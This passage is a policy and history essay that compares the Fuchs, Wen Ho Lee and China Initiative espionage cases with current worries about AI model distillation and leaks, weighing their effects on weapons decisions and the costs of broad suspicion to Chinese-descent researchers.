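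*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) uses FBI and Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) records to show that Truman learned of Fuchs's confession on 1 February, the day after he announced his decision on the bomb. The confession therefore could not have prompted the decision, despite the closeness of the dates. The paper also rejects a claim that the three officials who recommended the bomb already knew about Fuchs. One of them, AEC chairman David Lilienthal, wrote in his diary on 2 February, after a colleague told him the news, "The roof fell in today." An article from Oxford University Press says that Truman learned of the confession days before he decided, but it is a later retelling, and the records from that week are better evidence.

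| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| October 1949 | The AEC's scientific advisers oppose the Super |
| 23 November 1949 | The Joint Chiefs of Staff support it |
| 27 January 1950 | Fuchs confesses |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman approves work on the Super |
| 1 February 1950 | Truman learns about Fuchs |
| 10 March 1950 | Truman secretly approves preparations for production |

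The Soviet test started the argument over the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. Los Alamos responded to the test by proposing to speed up all its weapons work and move to a six-day week, according to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. Restricted Data's *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (2021) describes how the physicist Edward Teller and the AEC commissioner Lewis Strauss began pushing for the Super.

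The argument continued after the test. The AEC's advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, objected to the Super on moral and practical grounds. One of them, Lee DuBridge, calculated that a single Super would use the materials for eight atomic bombs, and that thirty atomic bombs could do the same job. In December the plan seemed to be failing.

Strauss argued that the Soviets could probably build a hydrogen bomb and might try, so the United States needed one. The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Truman said their paper "made a lot of sense". He approved the project in a seven-minute meeting. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes him complaining that the military was rushing him, but suggests he never seriously doubted what he would decide. The argument that persuaded him relied on what the Soviets could do, and would have been the same without a spy.

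Fuchs had more influence on Truman's next decision. In a letter to Lilienthal on 31 January, Truman (1950) asked the AEC to find out whether the bomb was feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the AEC and the Defense Department. On 10 March he approved preparations to manufacture it, before anyone knew whether it would work. Galison and Bernstein think that fear of what Fuchs had given away and a gloomy new assessment of what atomic bombing could achieve helped push him to do so. In July Truman asked Congress for $260 million for more production plants, but the Korean War had begun by then, so the request is poor evidence of Fuchs's influence.

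Officials assumed the worst about what Fuchs knew, and in March Truman approved preparations to produce a hydrogen bomb that no one yet knew how to build. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, compared the officials' fears with a secret history that the physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. Within months of Truman's January announcement, new calculations showed that the design Fuchs had seen was hopeless, because it needed far too much tritium, a rare and expensive form of hydrogen, and the reaction would probably have died out. The design that worked dates from 1951 and uses radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fuel. Bethe thought the Soviets would have wasted their time if they had followed Fuchs.

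Records that opened after the Cold War complicate this. The Russian weapons physicist German Goncharov reported in *Physics Today* in 1996 that Fuchs had passed on more material in 1948, including an early idea for using radiation in this way. The Soviet leadership responded by ordering more work on a hydrogen bomb that June. If Goncharov is right, the leak sped up the Soviet programme almost two years before it sped up the American one. Fuchs's help with the atomic bomb is less disputed, and Hirsch and Mathews estimate that it saved the Soviets one or perhaps two years.

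The case also came at a time of growing secrecy. Truman had already ordered officials and advisers not to discuss the Super when he heard about Fuchs. In March the AEC stopped its staff and consultants from discussing even the unclassified technical side of the weapon. Strauss told the FBI's director that the case would make other physicists "very careful of what they say publicly". Oppenheimer objected on television that the facts people needed to judge the policy were of little use to an enemy. In 2026, Helen Toner made a similar point to the Senate about AI companies.

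At the end of January, about half of Americans wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union before going ahead with the bomb. By March, after the news about Fuchs, 68% did.

### Wen Ho Lee and the Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA a document with design information on American nuclear warheads. Investigators looking for the source of the leak came to suspect Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American scientist who worked on simulations of nuclear explosions at Los Alamos. The laboratory fired him in March 1999, two days after the *New York Times* published an article about the suspected theft. In May a House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing design information on the most advanced American warheads.

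A grand jury indicted Lee in December on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets. He had copied weapons software from secure computers to an open network and to portable tapes, some of which investigators never found. The grand jury did not charge him with giving anything to China.

Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The case weakened badly when an FBI agent admitted giving incorrect testimony at a bail hearing. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national defence information and went free the same day. Judge James Parker apologised for the "unfair manner" in which the government had held him, and said that its top decision makers had "embarrassed our entire nation". Lee had still broken the law, and the missing tapes were a legitimate worry.

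In April 1999, American intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But China had also learned from publications, conferences and its own research, and the agencies said they couldn't determine how much each had contributed. For the same reason, it is hard to estimate how much distillation adds to Chinese AI models.

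Most of the changes at the weapons laboratories came before Lee's case reached court:

- In February 1998 President Clinton ordered an overhaul of counterintelligence at the Energy Department, which owns the laboratories.
- In April 1999 Los Alamos and two other laboratories suspended classified computing while their staff had security training.
- In October 1999 Congress created a separate agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, to run the laboratories. It also restricted visits by scientists from countries such as China.
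- The Energy Department introduced lie-detector tests for employees in sensitive jobs.

None of this led the United States to build weapons faster. It had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and it already had far more warheads than China.

The lie-detector tests were a doubtful improvement. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, imagined a workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 innocent people:

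8 / (8 + 1,598) ≈ 0.5%

Only about one in 200 of those who failed would therefore be a spy. An AI company that screened all its staff for disloyalty would face the same problem, because spies are rare and no test is very accurate.

The laboratories also risked losing people they needed. Two associations of Asian American academics urged scientists not to apply for jobs there.

The Cox committee began as an inquiry into American satellite companies that launched on Chinese rockets. In 1998, before the committee finished, Congress put commercial satellites under the strict export rules for weapons. A European competitor then began selling satellites without American parts, which helped it avoid the rules. In 2013, Congress allowed the government to relax the rules. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives than satellite buyers did, at least for now.

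### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft. It never published a clear definition of what counted as a China Initiative case, so the totals come from journalists. Alabama Public Radio (2024) reported more than 70 prosecutions, about 90% of which involved people who were ethnically Chinese. About a quarter ended in conviction, usually on much lesser charges. In 2021, *MIT Technology Review* found 77 cases, only 19 of which included a charge of trade-secret theft or economic espionage.

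The low conviction rate doesn't mean that the other defendants were all innocent, since some cases were still open in 2021 and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. The department also had successes. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. But prosecutors had charged him before the initiative began, so they evidently didn't need a special programme to bring the case.

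Many of the weaker cases were about paperwork. Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial under the initiative. FBI agents investigated him for 21 months as a possible spy, but prosecutors charged him with fraud and false statements for allegedly hiding his work at a Chinese university from NASA, which can't legally fund joint research with China. An agent admitted making false statements during the investigation. The jury couldn't agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu of all charges, ruling that no rational jury could find that he had meant to defraud NASA. He returned to his laboratory in February 2022, nearly two years after his arrest. The judge in Ding's case also threw out charges for lack of evidence of intent, but Ding still had seven theft convictions.

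The Justice Department dropped its case against Gang Chen, an MIT professor, in January 2022 and ended the China Initiative a month later. Matthew Olsen, who announced its end, said his review had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of bias, but he accepted that grouping cases under that name had created a harmful perception of bias.

### What it cost researchers

The best-known study is *Caught in the Crossfire*, which Yu Xie and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. In the winter of 2021–22 they surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent who had tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. About 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for more. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against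 the initiative, helped run the survey. Worried scientists may also have been more likely to reply.

A 2021 survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100 covered nearly 2,000 scientists at 83 universities. About 42% of those of Chinese descent felt that the American government had racially profiled them, compared with 9% of the others. These figures measure how the scientists felt, not what they did.

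Xie and colleagues also tracked where scientists worked by using the addresses on their papers. According to Science and Technology Daily, departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75% after the initiative began, and 2,621 left in 2021. The initiative can't explain the whole increase, because departures were already growing before 2018, Chinese universities were recruiting heavily, and the pandemic disrupted people's plans. The address on a scientist's papers can also change some time after the scientist moves.

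In a 2024 study, Ruixue Jia and colleagues examined the output of more than 113,000 American scientists who had published between 2010 and 2021. They compared scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues to those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After 2018 the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially when the researchers accounted for citations. The study concerns the National Institutes of Health's investigations of foreign ties, which began that year, so it is only indirect evidence about the Justice Department's programme. Together with the surveys, though, it is good evidence that broad suspicion harms even people who are never charged.

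### Attempts to bring it back

In 2025 House Republicans tried to revive the China Initiative through the report attached to a spending bill. Representative Chu and Senator Hirono, who opposed the idea, quote the report's instruction to "reestablish an office dedicated to countering espionage and influence efforts". The House Appropriations Committee approved the package by 34 votes to 28 in September, according to Advancing Justice – AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. More than 1,000 academics and other supporters of higher education also opposed it, Chemistry World's *Bid to resurrect US government’s controversial ‘China Initiative’ fails* reports, and lawmakers removed the wording in January 2026. Another House bill, H.R. 1468, would set up a "CCP Initiative" that reports to Congress every year, according to the text on Bill Sponsor.

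Some lawyers say the China Initiative has come back without its name. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) reports that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends researchers, described at a panel in June a "large uptick" in investigations of scientists with links to China. Most of the investigations had not led to charges. Some of Fisher's clients have had their homes searched or been stopped at the border. As a defence lawyer, he is well placed to notice such a change, but he mostly meets people who are already in trouble, and no public count exists to check his impression against.

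### What carries over to AI

The hydrogen bomb was a secret project with the government as its only customer, so Truman could change the pace of work with one order. No official has that control over AI development. AI companies set their own schedules and were already competing hard before the distillation accusations. A report of theft is therefore less likely to lead to anything like Truman's March order, unless the government takes a much larger part in AI development.

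Secrecy also protects less in AI than it did in the atomic bomb project, because much AI research is public and companies sell access to their best models. Fuchs learned things at Los Alamos that the Soviets couldn't read in a journal or buy.

The nearest nuclear equivalent of distillation may be the study of fallout. The first American hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, scattered material that could reveal that the fuel had been compressed. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that British scientists had discovered this principle from the debris of a 1955 Soviet test. He thought the Soviets had probably learned it from American debris too, but Soviet weapons scientists later said their analysis hadn't been good enough at the time. In both cases, a rival learns from something the owner has released, without needing a spy. But a rival could learn only an idea or two from fallout, whereas it can use a model's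 answers directly as training data. An AI company can also block a customer it catches distilling.

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, wanted to postpone the 1952 hydrogen bomb test. He expected the Soviets to learn from it, and he hoped both sides would agree not to test such a bomb. He thought the two countries could enforce the agreement themselves, because each could detect the other's tests. A training run doesn't leave fallout, so a similar agreement on AI would need another way to check compliance.

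The danger of assuming the worst applies more directly to AI leaks. In February 1950 American officials knew what Fuchs had seen but not whether it was any use. The calculations that exposed the faults in the design took only months, and Bethe said scientists could have done them earlier. Someone deciding how to respond to an AI leak can also ask whether the stolen material is any use. Google's engineers, for example, could test how much of the system a start-up could build from Ding's files.

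The evidence about researchers may matter even more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. The weapons laboratories could reserve secret work for people with security clearances, but American AI companies depend heavily on foreign-born staff, including many researchers who studied in China. If many of them left for Chinese companies, they would speed up Chinese AI research and take with them knowledge that no export control could recover.

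The surveys covered university scientists, many of whom rely on federal grants. Engineers at AI companies don't rely on those grants, and high pay may persuade more of them to stay. Companies can also guard against people like Ding by limiting who can open sensitive files and watching for unusual copying, without investigating everyone with ties to China. Hu was prosecuted over what he had told NASA, and better file protection would have given the FBI no reason to follow him.
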